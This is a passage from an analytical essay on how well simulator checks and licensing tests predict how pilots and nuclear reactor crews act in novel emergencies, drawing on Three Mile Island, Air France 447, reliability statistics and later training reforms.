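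Two months later, NLR also asked the pilots about their real flights. Eighteen replied, and half of them had met something startling or surprising since the course. Only one had used the technique to control their emotions during such an event, although seven had used it in other circumstances. Immediately after the course, 28 of the 44 had said they would use it. The gap is a small example of distribution shift, since the pilots readily used a new habit in the simulator session that taught it but seldom when surprised at work. NLR attributed this partly to the training being a single short course and to colleagues not having been trained, and recommended regular repetition.

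### Reactor crews whose procedures did not fit

Simulator studies of reactor operators come closer to a novel emergency, because researchers have watched licensed crews deal with events that their written instructions only partly covered. For *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) observed such crews at two American plants for the NRC. By then crews had detailed emergency procedures to follow step by step. The researchers wanted to know whether operators needed only to read and carry out the steps or also had to work out for themselves what was happening.

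Up to eleven crews at each plant took part during their regular requalification training. They included all the crews then on shift and crews made up of other licensed staff. This is an advantage over the pilot experiments, most of which relied on volunteers. Each crew normally faced two emergencies, and the researchers analysed 38 runs from video recordings.

In one emergency, coolant leaked from the reactor's high-pressure system into a low-pressure system used for cooling after shutdown. At one plant, the procedures required the crew to find and isolate the leak but did not explain how. The other plant had a procedure for this kind of leak, but the instructions the crews were following did not always lead to it, and it did not cover the whole problem. Most crews searched for the leak using plant diagrams and alarm printouts while continuing with the procedure for cooling the reactor.

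The other emergency resembled the accident at Three Mile Island. The steam generators lost their feedwater, and a relief valve on the pressurizer was leaking. The procedures for restoring the feedwater were no help with the valve. The leak was also hard to notice, because the crew's efforts to restore cooling changed the readings in a similar way. Most crews nevertheless worked out that cooling alone could not explain the readings, and identified the leak.

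The crews were less good at using the discretion the procedures gave them. At one plant, a note allowed crews to start the emergency cooling system if conditions got worse. Most did not realise that the decision was theirs, and few weighed the advantages against the drawbacks. Most let conditions worsen until the procedure gave a more explicit instruction.

At the other plant, the crews restored the feedwater and then returned to an earlier procedure that included steps that would have cut it off again. Most recognised that those steps no longer suited the situation and skipped them. However, two crews attributed the signs of the leaking valve to cooling and at first decided not to start the emergency system.

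In each of the four versions, at least one crew, or about 10 per cent, had trouble finding the source of the problem and dealing with it. That figure is approximate because four failures in 38 independent runs would be compatible with a true rate between about 3 and 25 per cent. These runs were also not fully independent, since many crews did two.

The crews probably knew about the individual faults already, since few American operators after 1979 could have been unaware that a relief valve might leak. The combination was difficult because one fault hid another and the procedure was written for only one of them. This went further than the changed presentations in most of the pilot experiments, and most of the licensed crews managed it. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a licence is no evidence of how crews will act in unfamiliar situations, though here too there were no unlicensed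 crews to compare them with. A failure rate near one in ten would still be alarming if such combinations were common.

Massaiu (2016), in *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies*, a paper from the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, notes that operators in real events have faced situations their emergency procedures did not fully cover and have acted on their own judgment. The NRC has since used simulated accidents to check human reliability analysis, the methods used to predict how likely operators are to make particular mistakes. It compared analysts' predictions with what crews at an American plant did, and its conclusions about the methods' strengths and weaknesses largely agreed with those of an earlier international study. Licensing examinations would benefit from a similar check, in which each crew's marks are used to predict how it will act in an accident it has not rehearsed,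 and the prediction is then compared with what the crew does.

### What pilots expect in a simulator

Everyone who enters a simulator expects something to go wrong. NLR found it almost impossible to produce the startle and surprise of a real emergency there, and one KLM pilot complained that the promised shocks had never come. The 2026 paper *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* used scenarios intended to cause a lot of startle, a lot of surprise, both or neither. The researchers included extra surprising scenarios because they expected to have trouble surprising enough of the pilots.

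Pilots who are waiting for a failure and know they cannot die will probably do better than they would in flight, so the experiments may well understate the effect of surprise. Other features work in the opposite direction. For example, the Dutch researchers had airline pilots fly a light aircraft alone, without the usual colleague to share the work and perhaps notice a mistake. Nobody can calculate the net effect of these influences, so the direction of the results is more trustworthy than their size.

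Very few of the failures were of a kind that pilots do not usually train for. Among the four in the COOL experiment, only the shifting cargo was. None of the 24 pilots identified it, and one lost control after fully extending the flaps for landing, but the researchers judged that almost all the pilots had responded adequately to the failures they faced. A single scenario in a simulated light aircraft is weak evidence about airliners, but the result agrees with the record of real recoveries, in which crews landed safely without fully understanding what had broken.

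The results of these experiments are also hard to combine. In their FAA-funded review, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) judged that a formal meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies statistically, was not possible.

The most direct test of the strong form would compare pilots' marks in recurrent checks with their conduct in an unexpected event. Landman and colleagues recorded their pilots' ages, flying hours, rank and general anxiety, but not those marks. NLR's trial offers a rough substitute because it included instructors, whom airlines usually choose from their more experienced pilots. Before the training, four of the eight instructors and four of the eleven other pilots called out their observations before interpreting them. The instructors did slightly better, but chance could easily explain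 the difference. An experiment would need about 200 pilots in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

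## Why success in tested conditions does not settle conduct elsewhere

Until someone runs an experiment of that size, statistics and psychology are the best guides to how much one can infer from a pass. The statistical limits apply to any run of successes, whoever or whatever produced it, and the psychology explains why people can do well in familiar conditions and badly in others.

### What a run of passes can show

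Suppose a pilot has a fixed but unknown probability p of failing a check, and the result of one check does not affect the next. The chance of passing n checks in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A weak pilot could pass them all by luck, but this becomes less likely as n grows. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would make such a run less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value they cannot reject is the one for which

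(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this limit for small medical trials in which no patient is harmed. Taking logarithms gives a simpler version. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this shortcut to surgeons who report an operation with no complications, for samples above 30.

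A pilot who had passed 300 checks without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to 1 per cent. No pilot takes that many checks, since two a year for thirty years make 60, and a pilot who passed all 60 could still have a failure rate of almost 5 per cent. An authority could reach 300 by pooling the results of many pilots, but the 1 per cent limit would then apply to the pilots' average failure rate, and a few of them might fail much more often.

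The formula also applies to something that people should have done but never did. None of the 13 crews whose flights the BEA studied applied the unreliable airspeed procedure. If those crews had been a random sample, one could be 95 per cent confident that no more than 20.6 per cent of all crews would have applied it. (This is the exact limit; the shortcut, which is too rough for so small a sample, gives 23 per cent.) They were not a random sample, so the limit is only a rough guide.

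None of the 13 crews lost control of the aircraft either. By the same arithmetic, this is consistent with crews losing control in up to a fifth of such failures. The sample was also certain to look safe in this respect because it excluded Flight 447, whose crew did lose control.

### The part of the risk that familiar tests leave open

Such limits hold only for the conditions that produced the data. Let f be the rate at which crews fail in familiar emergencies, g the rate at which they fail in novel ones, and q the share of emergencies that are novel. The overall failure rate is then

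R = (1 − q)f + qg.

The table uses invented figures, with 1 emergency in 100 novel and crews failing in 1 familiar emergency in 1,000.

| Failure rate in novel emergencies (g) | Overall failure rate (R) | Share of all failures that occur in novel emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 9% |
| 10% | 0.20% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.60% | 83% |
| 100% | 1.10% | 91% |

Tests drawn only from familiar emergencies can be used to estimate f, but g could still be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The overall rate could therefore lie anywhere in a range of width q, which here is one percentage point. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate of f more precise without narrowing that range.

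The second row of the table also helps explain why accident reports describe so many strange emergencies. Crews in that row cope with 90 per cent of novel emergencies, but half of all their failures happen in the 1 per cent of cases that are novel. As training removes the familiar failures, novel emergencies account for a larger share of those that remain, even if crews get no worse at handling them.

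An examiner who drew tests at random from all the emergencies that crews meet would learn little about g. With these figures, 300 tests would include about three novel emergencies. Passing all 300 would put an upper limit of 1 per cent on the overall failure rate, which might satisfy an authority concerned only with total risk. But passing the three novel ones would lower the upper limit on g only to 63 per cent. To learn more, the examiner would have to set novel emergencies far more often than they occur, and could set only those that somebody had thought of.

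### A limit on error when conditions change

Computer scientists have worked out when success in one set of conditions does guarantee success in another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered rules that sort cases into two classes, such as a spam filter built from one group's email and then used by somebody else. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their result is

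ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ.

Here h is the rule, and H is the whole class of rules from which it comes. The other terms have these meanings:

- ε_S(h) is the share of cases that h gets wrong in the tested conditions, and ε_T(h) the share it gets wrong in the new ones.
- ½d measures how far the conditions have changed. Any two rules in H disagree with each other in some share of the tested cases and some share of the new ones. ½d is the largest difference between those shares that any pair of rules produces.
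- λ is the lowest total that a single rule in H can achieve when its error rates in the two sets of conditions are added together.

The proof compares h with the best joint rule, which is the rule that achieves λ. In the new conditions, h can be wrong only where the best joint rule is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often in the new conditions than in the tested conditions. In the tested conditions, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these amounts gives the formula.

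Three Mile Island shows how the guarantee can disappear. One rule is to cut back the water whenever the pressurizer level rises, and another is to do so only if the pressure is rising too. These rules always led to the same action in the conditions the operators had practised, but to opposite actions in the accident. The rules go from disagreeing in none of the cases to disagreeing in all of them, so ½d equals 1 and the formula's upper limit on the error rate is 100 per cent or more.

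The value of λ depends on what the person takes into account. An operator who looks only at the water level has no rule that works in both situations, because the right response to a rising level is less water in one and more in the other. An operator who also looks at the pressure can follow a single rule that works in both.

To use the formula, an examiner must assume that λ is small and needs a sample of cases from the new conditions, though not their correct answers. No such sample exists for an emergency that nobody has met. But pilots' reports and flight recordings of unreliable airspeed at high altitude existed before Flight 447 crashed, and anyone could have compared them with the training.

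According to the BEA, Air France's programme for 2008–2009 contained a briefing on airspeed failures in all phases of flight and one simulator exercise, set shortly after take-off. All three pilots of Flight 447 had done the exercise in the fifteen months before the accident. In the exercise, the flight controls stayed in their normal mode and no alarm went off. In the real failures, the controls left that mode and alarms went off.

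Ben-David and colleagues estimate how much two sets of conditions differ by training a classifier to tell them apart. The more easily it does so, the more they differ. A pilot could have distinguished that exercise from those flights at a glance. The airline and Airbus cited the "practical impossibility of training for a procedure in all phases of flight" and chose the phase they thought most critical, close to the ground.

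The formula gives only an upper limit, so a pilot may do far better in new conditions than it guarantees, as most crews did when their airspeed readings failed. A large difference between training and reality therefore removes a reason for confidence but does not predict failure. This supports only the weak form of the argument.

### Proving that failures are very rare

Even if conditions never change, tests cannot establish the very low failure rates that aviation demands. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long engineers would have to run a computer system to check that its chance of failing on a ten-hour flight was no more than one in a billion. They judged the software only by its outputs, as behavioural certification does. At a one-in-a-billion failure rate per flight, engineers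 running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years, and one failure is far too few for a reliable estimate.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only one half, and the chance of another million is about one in a thousand.

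Examiners would have to watch crews fly nearly 1.9 million simulated flights in a row without an accident to confirm, by testing alone, the airlines' record of one accident in about 629,000 jet flights. Actual checks cover far fewer flights. The evidence that airline crews are this safe comes from millions of ordinary flights, which include novel emergencies only as often as they happen to occur.

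Engineers still disagree about how much testing can achieve. Ashmore argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in all. Bishop accepted in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that tests can establish an upper limit on the failure rate, but thought this limit too high in practice for systems such as aircraft electronics.

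In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied ever having set one numerical limit for all systems. They noted that cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, and that doubts about the test equipment had therefore become more important. For example, even a million exercises on the Lynchburg simulator would never have produced steam outside the pressurizer.

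### Skills, rules and knowledge

In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished three levels at which people control a system. Skill-based behaviour is smooth and needs no conscious attention. A pilot holding a steady height by hand relies mostly on it. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule, learned from experience or taken from a written procedure. When no rule fits, the person has to use knowledge-based behaviour, which means setting a goal, using a mental model of how the system works to form a plan, and predicting what the plan would do.

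An operator can use the same instrument reading in different ways. An operator following a rule treats it as what Rasmussen called a sign, which prompts an action, while one reasoning about the system treats it as a symbol, which stands for something happening inside the machine. A sign does not help the operator predict how the system will respond to a disturbance nobody has met before.

Rasmussen took his main example from the Three Mile Island operators' testimony to Congress. Edward Frederick told the committee that he had interpreted the pressurizer gauge using the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents the designers had anticipated. Craig Faust, the other operator at the panels, described the crew trying to decide which of several procedures to follow, although nobody had written one for their situation. For Rasmussen, this showed how hard it is to stop searching for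 a rule that does not exist.

He also thought that people acquire rules by a kind of "survival of the fittest", keeping those that have worked. A rule therefore reflects the conditions in which it succeeded. If a crew has met an emergency only in training, its rules for that emergency reflect the conditions the instructor set.

Pilots can pass much of a proficiency check using only what Rasmussen called skill-based and rule-based behaviour. Holding a speed within 5 knots is mainly a skill, and carrying out memory items is following a rule. The examiner sees a correct action and usually cannot tell which level of behaviour produced it. A familiar failure with unfamiliar symptoms may still call only for rule-based behaviour, but an event nobody anticipated calls for Rasmussen's third level, knowledge-based behaviour.

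### What automation leaves to the crew

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why crews may be least prepared for the cases that need the most skill. She pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must watch the automatic system and take over if it fails, which requires both manual skill and the ability to diagnose the fault.

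Skills fade without use. In a passage quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018), Bainbridge warned that a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Operators also tend to take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, which requires more skill than usual.

Automation also changes which emergencies reach the crew. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 990 of every 1,000 emergencies are familiar and 10 are novel. If automatic systems handle nine-tenths of the familiar ones and none of the novel ones, the crew face 99 familiar emergencies and 10 novel ones, so the novel share rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. The crew face fewer emergencies in total and may well be safer, but they get less real practice. Simulator sessions can replace the lost practice for the failures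 on the syllabus.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes a more favourable view of people, treating the variability of their performance as something the usual safety measures need in order to work. A strict examiner would have failed the crews who landed safely without using the airspeed procedure, but they are a fair example of how that variability can help.

### Finding the right frame

Surprise makes it harder to reason about an unfamiliar problem. Landman and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Gary Klein and others, say people interpret events through a frame, a mental structure that connects related knowledge and procedures. When what they see no longer fits the frame, they may have to replace it, which the researchers call reframing. Reframing takes effort, can require knowledge-based reasoning, and is easily disrupted by stress. People who fail at it may become confused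 and lose track of what is happening, or they may adopt a new frame that is also wrong.

Announcing an exercise removes most of the work of recognizing the problem and choosing a procedure, because a pilot who expects a stall has both in mind before it happens. This may be why Landman and colleagues saw more orderly recoveries when they announced the stall.

In *Two Courses of Expertise*, the psychologists Hatano and Inagaki (1984) distinguished routine from adaptive experts. According to Global Cognition, a website on the psychology of thinking, routine experts reliably solve standard problems with procedures they have used many times, while adaptive experts can also invent new procedures. The two may perform equally well on a standard problem. If marks depend on speed, the routine expert may even do better, since asking why a procedure works takes time.

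Hatano and Inagaki thought that adaptive expertise develops where tasks vary naturally, where people can experiment without much at stake, and where their colleagues value understanding as well as quick results. A pilot's check offers little of this, because its items are standard and the pilot's job depends on the result. Ordinary flying is more varied, since weather, traffic and minor faults differ from day to day.

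These labels can become circular. If the only evidence that a captain was an adaptive expert is that the captain saved the aircraft, adaptive expertise does not explain the rescue. The distinction helps with licensing only if an examiner can measure adaptive expertise before the emergency, for example by asking candidates to explain an unfamiliar set of readings.

### Whether general ability carries over

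An examiner could fairly reply that a check reveals more than skill at the items in it. An employer who asks a translator for a sample page wants to know how they will handle other texts. Similarly, a pilot who flies accurately with one engine dead, keeps track of the fuel and speaks clearly to a colleague has shown abilities that would help in almost any emergency.

A pass is weak evidence of such abilities if candidates who lack them would usually pass too. Suppose that half of all candidates understand the aircraft and the other half have only memorised what to do in each exercise. If the first group passes 99 per cent of checks and the second 90 per cent, a single pass raises the probability that a candidate understands the aircraft from 50 to 52 per cent. Ten passes raise it to 72 per cent if the results are independent. But if the second group also passes 99 per cent of checks, the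 probability stays at 50 per cent however many checks the candidate passes. Predictable exercises help candidates who memorise, so passing them is weaker evidence of understanding.

The objection therefore assumes that whatever produced the correct behaviour in the check will also guide the examinee's conduct in the new emergency and lead to the right actions there. A behavioural test cannot establish this by itself.

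Engineers face the same problem when they judge a new product by older ones. Littlewood and Strigini found that such judgments need close similarity between the old and new cases, continuity between them, or strong beliefs that rest on other evidence. Continuity means, for example, that an engineer can trust a structure under a normal load if it has withstood a heavier one. Likewise, a pilot who can land in a 30-knot crosswind can very probably land in a 20-knot one. But an engine failure and a false stall warning differ in kind, so continuity does not support an inference from how a pilot handles one to how they would handle the other.

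A licensing authority can also legitimately base its beliefs on evidence other than tests. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that someone estimating the rate of an event that has never occurred should use all the available information instead of pretending to have none. An observer who knew only the results of tests in familiar conditions would have no basis for estimating the failure rate in novel ones, but a licensing authority also knows a great deal about people. For example, it knows that pilots want to survive, and that someone who can explain why water boils at low pressure can often use that knowledge elsewhere. But if most of its confidence comes from such background knowledge, it should not attribute that confidence to the licensing check.

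The assumption that tested skills carry over to untested conditions is fairly safe for basic flying, because air flows over a wing in the same way whatever has broken. This is a good reason to reject the strong form of the argument against it. The assumption is much less safe for diagnosis, where it can fail in two ways. A surprised pilot may have the right skill and not use it, or a crew may apply its training where it does not fit. At Three Mile Island, the operators did what had served them well in training, and it led them to cut off the cooling water.

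## What changed in training and testing, and whether it helped

In response to these accidents, regulators added the situations crews had mishandled to the syllabus, began training crews for surprises in general, and asked for procedures that let a crew act correctly before knowing what had gone wrong.

### Adding the missed situation

The American rule on stall training came from the crash of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009, less than four months before the loss of Flight 447. When the stall warning went off during the approach, the captain pulled the control column back instead of pushing it forward, and the crash killed 50 people. Congress ordered new training the following year, which led to the FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013). The FAA counted eleven accidents between 1988 and 2009 that the new requirements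 might have prevented or made less severe.

American airline pilots must now use a full-flight simulator every two years to practice flying by hand without reliable airspeed, recovering from upsets (abnormal attitudes or speeds) and recovering from a full stall with an instructor guiding them, according to eCFR's *Pilots*, the government's online text of the rule, as of July 2026. Airlines had until 12 March 2019 to adopt the training, and pilots already flying had until 31 March 2020 to complete it, according to the FAA. One obstacle was that many simulators lacked the data to reproduce a full stall, as the Flight Safety Foundation reported. Technical standards for them came only in March 2016, according to the FAA's *Air Carrier Training*.

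The BEA made 41 recommendations after Flight 447. EASA's *Upset Prevention and Recovery Training (UPRT)* (2015) lists French recommendations from 2012 among the reasons for the agency's new rules, which took effect in May 2016. Under EASA's *Annex II to ED Decision 2015/012/R* (2015), airline pilots practise recovering from a stall near the aircraft's maximum operating altitude at least once every three years. The syllabus also covers loss of reliable airspeed and partial loss of the flight computers' protections, so it now includes the main elements of the Flight 447 accident.

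American pilots practise a full stall. In Europe, the only compulsory stall exercise is still the approach to one, according to EASA's *Which pilots need to undergo what kind of UPRT?*, and pilots recover at the first signs. EASA's experts doubted that full stalls were worth practising, and most simulators then in use misrepresented how an aircraft behaves in one. Their caution is reasonable, given what reactor operators learned about pressure and water level from the Lynchburg simulator. But only the American exercise comes close to what happened on Flight 447, whose crew spent most of their last minutes in a full stall.

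An earlier accident shows that a badly designed exercise can do harm. In November 2001 an American Airlines Airbus A300 flew into the turbulent wake of another aircraft after leaving New York. The co-pilot responded with such violent rudder movements that the tail fin broke off, and 265 people died. The NTSB found that a simulator exercise in the airline's upset-recovery training could have given him an exaggerated idea of what a wake does and how strongly to respond. The FAA cited the case when it required instructors to learn the limits of their simulators.

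Reactor operators also got better simulators. A 1982 law directed the NRC to set requirements for simulator training, and a 1987 rule gave each plant until May 1991 to provide either a simulator matched to its own control room or an approved substitute. Newer computer models could represent steam in the loops. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, partly to share incident reports between plants, which nobody had done effectively after Davis-Besse.

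An added exercise can help in more emergencies if it isn't tied to one cause. On 28 December 2014, an AirAsia Airbus A320 was cruising towards Singapore when a fault in its rudder system kept setting off warnings. The crew apparently tried to clear them by cutting power to two flight computers. The autopilot disconnected, the aircraft lost its stall protection, and the co-pilot held the stick back until the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 162 people on board. Because the airspeed readings had been working, practice at flying without them would not have applied to this accident, but practice at recovering from high-altitude stalls would have. Indonesian investigators found that the pilots had received no upset recovery training on the A320.

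Even a broad exercise can teach a response that is wrong elsewhere. In February 2018 the crew of a Saratov Airlines jet left Moscow without switching on the heating for the airspeed probes, and the probes iced up. As the displayed speed fell, the captain pushed the nose down and flew the aircraft into the ground, killing all 71 people on board. Lowering the nose saves a stalling aircraft, but a pilot also has to judge whether the speed reading is true.

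### Training for the unexpected

After Flight 447, the BEA asked for training scenarios that included the effects of surprise, in a recommendation that EASA reproduced. NLR noted that European rules now address startle and surprise in teamwork training, upset training and evidence-based training. KLM refined the calming technique tested in NLR's trial for use in its recurrent training.

The rules are less demanding in practice than they appear. EASA's *Loss of control prevention and recovery training* (2017) acknowledges that surprise is hard to create in a simulator, and advises that an instructor lead stall exercises so that they do not arise unannounced during a realistic flight. The pilot therefore usually knows that a stall is coming, which was the easier condition in the Dutch stall experiment.

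EASA expected new pilots to experience surprise in a real aircraft. Before their first type rating for an airliner, they take a course with at least five hours of theory and three hours of flying. The course is meant to prepare them for the physical and psychological effects of an upset. According to EASA, the regulation entered into force on 20 December 2018, and the course became compulsory a year later for training that began from then on. Captains who qualified earlier do not have to take it.

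Evidence-based training is more ambitious. An instructor watches a crew fly a realistic simulator session, grades broad competencies such as communication, decision-making and manual flying, and then uses the rest of the module to work on the crew's weaknesses. According to EASA, airlines in the EU could adopt a mixed version from 2015, which kept the existing checks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/2036* (2020) introduced the full version, which replaces them. The transition is still under way, and EASA's *Regulatory guidance for transition to EBT* (2025) sets out how authorities and airlines should manage it.

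The regulation contains an unusually explicit statement of the inference that critics of behavioural certification question. It sorts demanding malfunctions by five characteristics:

- how quickly the crew must act
- how complex the malfunction is
- how far it degrades control of the aircraft
- whether instruments are lost
- how much work its consequences create

A pilot who has shown proficiency in one malfunction counts as proficient in others with the same characteristics. A pilot who coped well when a display went blank might therefore also count as proficient in handling false airspeed readings, since both involve a loss of instrumentation. But a false reading is harder to recognize as a failure than a blank display, because it looks like a true one. Two of the thirteen crews in the BEA's study thought that a different set of sensors was at fault.

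Crews cannot rehearse every failure of a modern aircraft, so their training has to assume that skills practised on some failures carry over to others. Mike Miller directs training engineering at Boeing, which sells this kind of training. He told FlightGlobal that a pilot who manages the workload well during an electrical or hydraulic fault should be able to do the same with "a problem that maybe we didn't even think could happen". This is plausible for sharing out tasks and staying calm, which Qantas 32 required as much as any routine failure does. It is less plausible for diagnosis, which depends on knowing the particular system.

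American officials remain unconvinced by competency-based training, of which evidence-based training is one form. The United States and IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' unions, submitted *Supporting Enhancements in Pilot Competence Through Modification to ICAO Competency-Based Training* to the 2025 assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency. According to FlightGlobal, they complained that there had been "no comparative trials against conventional training" and that instructors grade the same behaviour differently. The FAA planned to begin its own review in 2026. It already lets airlines adapt their training to their own data under a voluntary programme dating from 1990.

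Dubois reports in *Daily Memo*, an Aviation Week column, that experts are beginning to measure the benefits of evidence-based training in airline operations. Without a comparison group, it will be hard to separate those benefits from the effects of other differences between airlines that adopted the training and those that didn't. The experiment with varied and predictable practice is better evidence that less predictable training can help, but it tested a half-hour exercise rather than a three-year programme.

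Airlines could test the equivalence rule with grades they already collect. If the rule is sound, pilots who do well in one malfunction involving lost instruments should also tend to do well in a different one months later, even after accounting for their overall skill. A weak correlation between the two grades would mean that the regulation gives pilots credit for abilities they have not shown. But inconsistent grading could also hide a real correlation, so instructors would first have to grade consistently.

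### Acting without a diagnosis

Before 1979, reactor operators normally had to identify an accident before they could choose a procedure for it. If they mistook a leak for something else, they followed the wrong instructions. After Three Mile Island, the NRC asked for procedures based on symptoms, and in the early 1980s groups of plant owners wrote them with the reactor manufacturers. These procedures start from the conditions that keep the fuel safe, such as enough water and a working way to remove heat, and tell operators how to restore any that are missing. Crews still try to find the cause, but they can take the most urgent actions without knowing it.

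The decision to cut back the emergency water ruined the core at Three Mile Island. Under the procedures written for Westinghouse reactors, operators may stop the emergency pumps only if four conditions hold at the same time. The table applies those conditions to the moment when Edward Frederick cut the flow, about four and a half minutes into the accident.

| Condition for stopping the pumps | Three Mile Island | Met? |
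|---|---|---|
| The coolant is well below its boiling point | Less than about 15°C below, and getting closer | No |
| The steam generators can remove heat | Closed valves were blocking the feedwater | No |
| The pressure is steady or rising | Falling | No |
| The pressurizer holds enough water | Level high and rising | Yes |

The first entry is calculated from the pressure and temperature of the water. The emergency pumps started when the pressure fell to about 110 atmospheres, at which water boils at just under 320°C. The water in the loops was at roughly 304°C, so it was about 15°C below boiling, and this margin shrank as the pressure kept falling. In its first instructions after the accident, the NRC asked for a margin of 28°C (50°F).

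Three of the four conditions were not met, so a crew following this procedure would have left the pumps running without needing to know that the relief valve was open, that steam was about to form in the loops, or why the level was rising. The core would have stayed covered while the crew looked for the cause. Another step in the procedure would have helped them find it, because it tells operators to check the relief valve and to close the block valve if the relief valve will not shut. Frederick's training had directed him mainly to the fourth condition, the only one that seemed to permit what he did.

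The procedures also required better instruments. The NRC told plants to install a more direct indicator of whether the relief valve was open and a display of how far the coolant was from boiling, so that operators no longer had to work these out themselves.

The NRC also required a shift technical adviser from January 1980. The adviser had to have a degree in engineering or science, or equivalent training, and was to assess the state of the plant without working the controls. At Three Mile Island, a supervisor arriving for the next shift may have been the one who suggested closing the block valve, which is some evidence that a fresh observer helps. In 1985 the NRC allowed plants to give the role to a suitably qualified senior operator on the same shift. That made the adviser more familiar with the plant but less independent of the crew.

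These reforms were tested on 9 June 1985, when Davis-Besse lost all feedwater, partly because an operator pressed the wrong buttons. Under the plant's procedure, once the steam generators could no longer cool the reactor, the crew was to pump water into it and let the water out through the relief valve. The shift supervisor understood this but held off because he expected the feedwater to return soon and knew that the procedure would spill radioactive water inside the reactor building. The crew restored the feedwater within minutes, and the core was unharmed. The relief valve also stuck open, as it had in 1977, but this time an operator quickly closed the block valve. The technical adviser, who was resting elsewhere on the site, arrived too late to help much.

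The crew recovered from a severe combination of failures and handled the stuck valve far better than in 1977. But the supervisor delayed an action that the procedure plainly required. Operators who don't need to diagnose the fault still have to decide to act, especially when the safe action is costly. Roth and colleagues later observed similar hesitation in the crews they studied.

Aviation also has procedures that pilots can follow without diagnosing the cause of the problem. EASA's stall procedure tells them to disconnect the autopilot and automatic thrust at the first sign of a stall and push the nose down until the warning stops, accepting the loss of height. Airbus's memory items for unreliable airspeed work in the same way, but none of the thirteen crews in the BEA's study had used them. Crews must still recognise the symptom that calls for the procedure.

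### What happened to the accident record

Three airliners stalled in the cruise and crashed between June 2009 and December 2014: Air France 447, Air Algérie 5017 and AirAsia 8501. No passenger jet was lost this way in the next ten years. This is encouraging, but three accidents are a small number to judge a trend from. If they had been equally likely at any time in those roughly sixteen years, the chance of all three falling in the first six would have been about 5 per cent. The evidence for a change is weaker than that figure implies, because the period was chosen to begin with an accident.

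The training was also only one of many changes. Airlines replaced the type of probe that had iced up on Flight 447, and Airbus and the airlines told crews far more about the failure. In the United States, new co-pilots have needed a full airline transport licence since 2013, which for most of them means 1,500 flying hours instead of 250. The FAA held back other parts of its planned training reform because it first wanted to see the combined effect of so many changes.

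A good safety record since the new training became mandatory also cannot show that the rule caused it, because the record had clearly improved before then. American passenger airlines had no fatal loss-of-control crash in the ten years between the Colgan accident and the deadline for the training. Early adoption by some airlines may explain part of that improvement, and the FAA had published advice on stall training in 2012.

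The eleven accidents the FAA identified in 22 years amount to one every two years. At that rate, almost four more would be expected between the March 2019 deadline and December 2026, or about two if the training had halved the risk. But even if the training had done nothing, there would be about a one-in-four chance of two or fewer accidents in that period.

Loss-of-control accidents have continued elsewhere. In January 2021 a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737 rolled over and crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 62 people on board. The thrust of one engine had fallen while the other stayed high, and the crew did not notice in time. Indonesian investigators thought the lack of a national standard for upset training may have contributed. That is consistent with the training being useful, but one accident cannot show that it would have prevented the crash.

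American reactors have improved on most measures. A typical reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The NRC also estimates how close each serious incident came to damaging a core. It classed a badly corroded reactor lid, found at Davis-Besse in 2002, as a "significant" precursor, and no incident in the next two decades reached that level.

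These figures are weak evidence of how operators would handle a novel emergency. Fewer shutdowns mostly reflect better maintenance and equipment, and they also give crews less experience of real upsets, which is consistent with Bainbridge's argument about automation. The corroded lid was a failure of inspection and management that no control-room examination could have detected. The simulator studies are better evidence about crews, but nobody ran the same emergencies with crews using the old procedures for comparison.

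### How far the tested conditions now reach

Adding an accident to the syllabus widens the range of conditions in which crews are tested. This is worth doing, because accidents often repeat earlier incidents, but how crews will act outside that range remains as uncertain as before. It is also slow. The deadline for every American airline pilot to have practised a full stall came eleven years after the Colgan crash. Evidence-based training aims to prepare crews for conditions outside the range, but its central assumption, that competence in one malfunction carries over to another, has yet to be tested.

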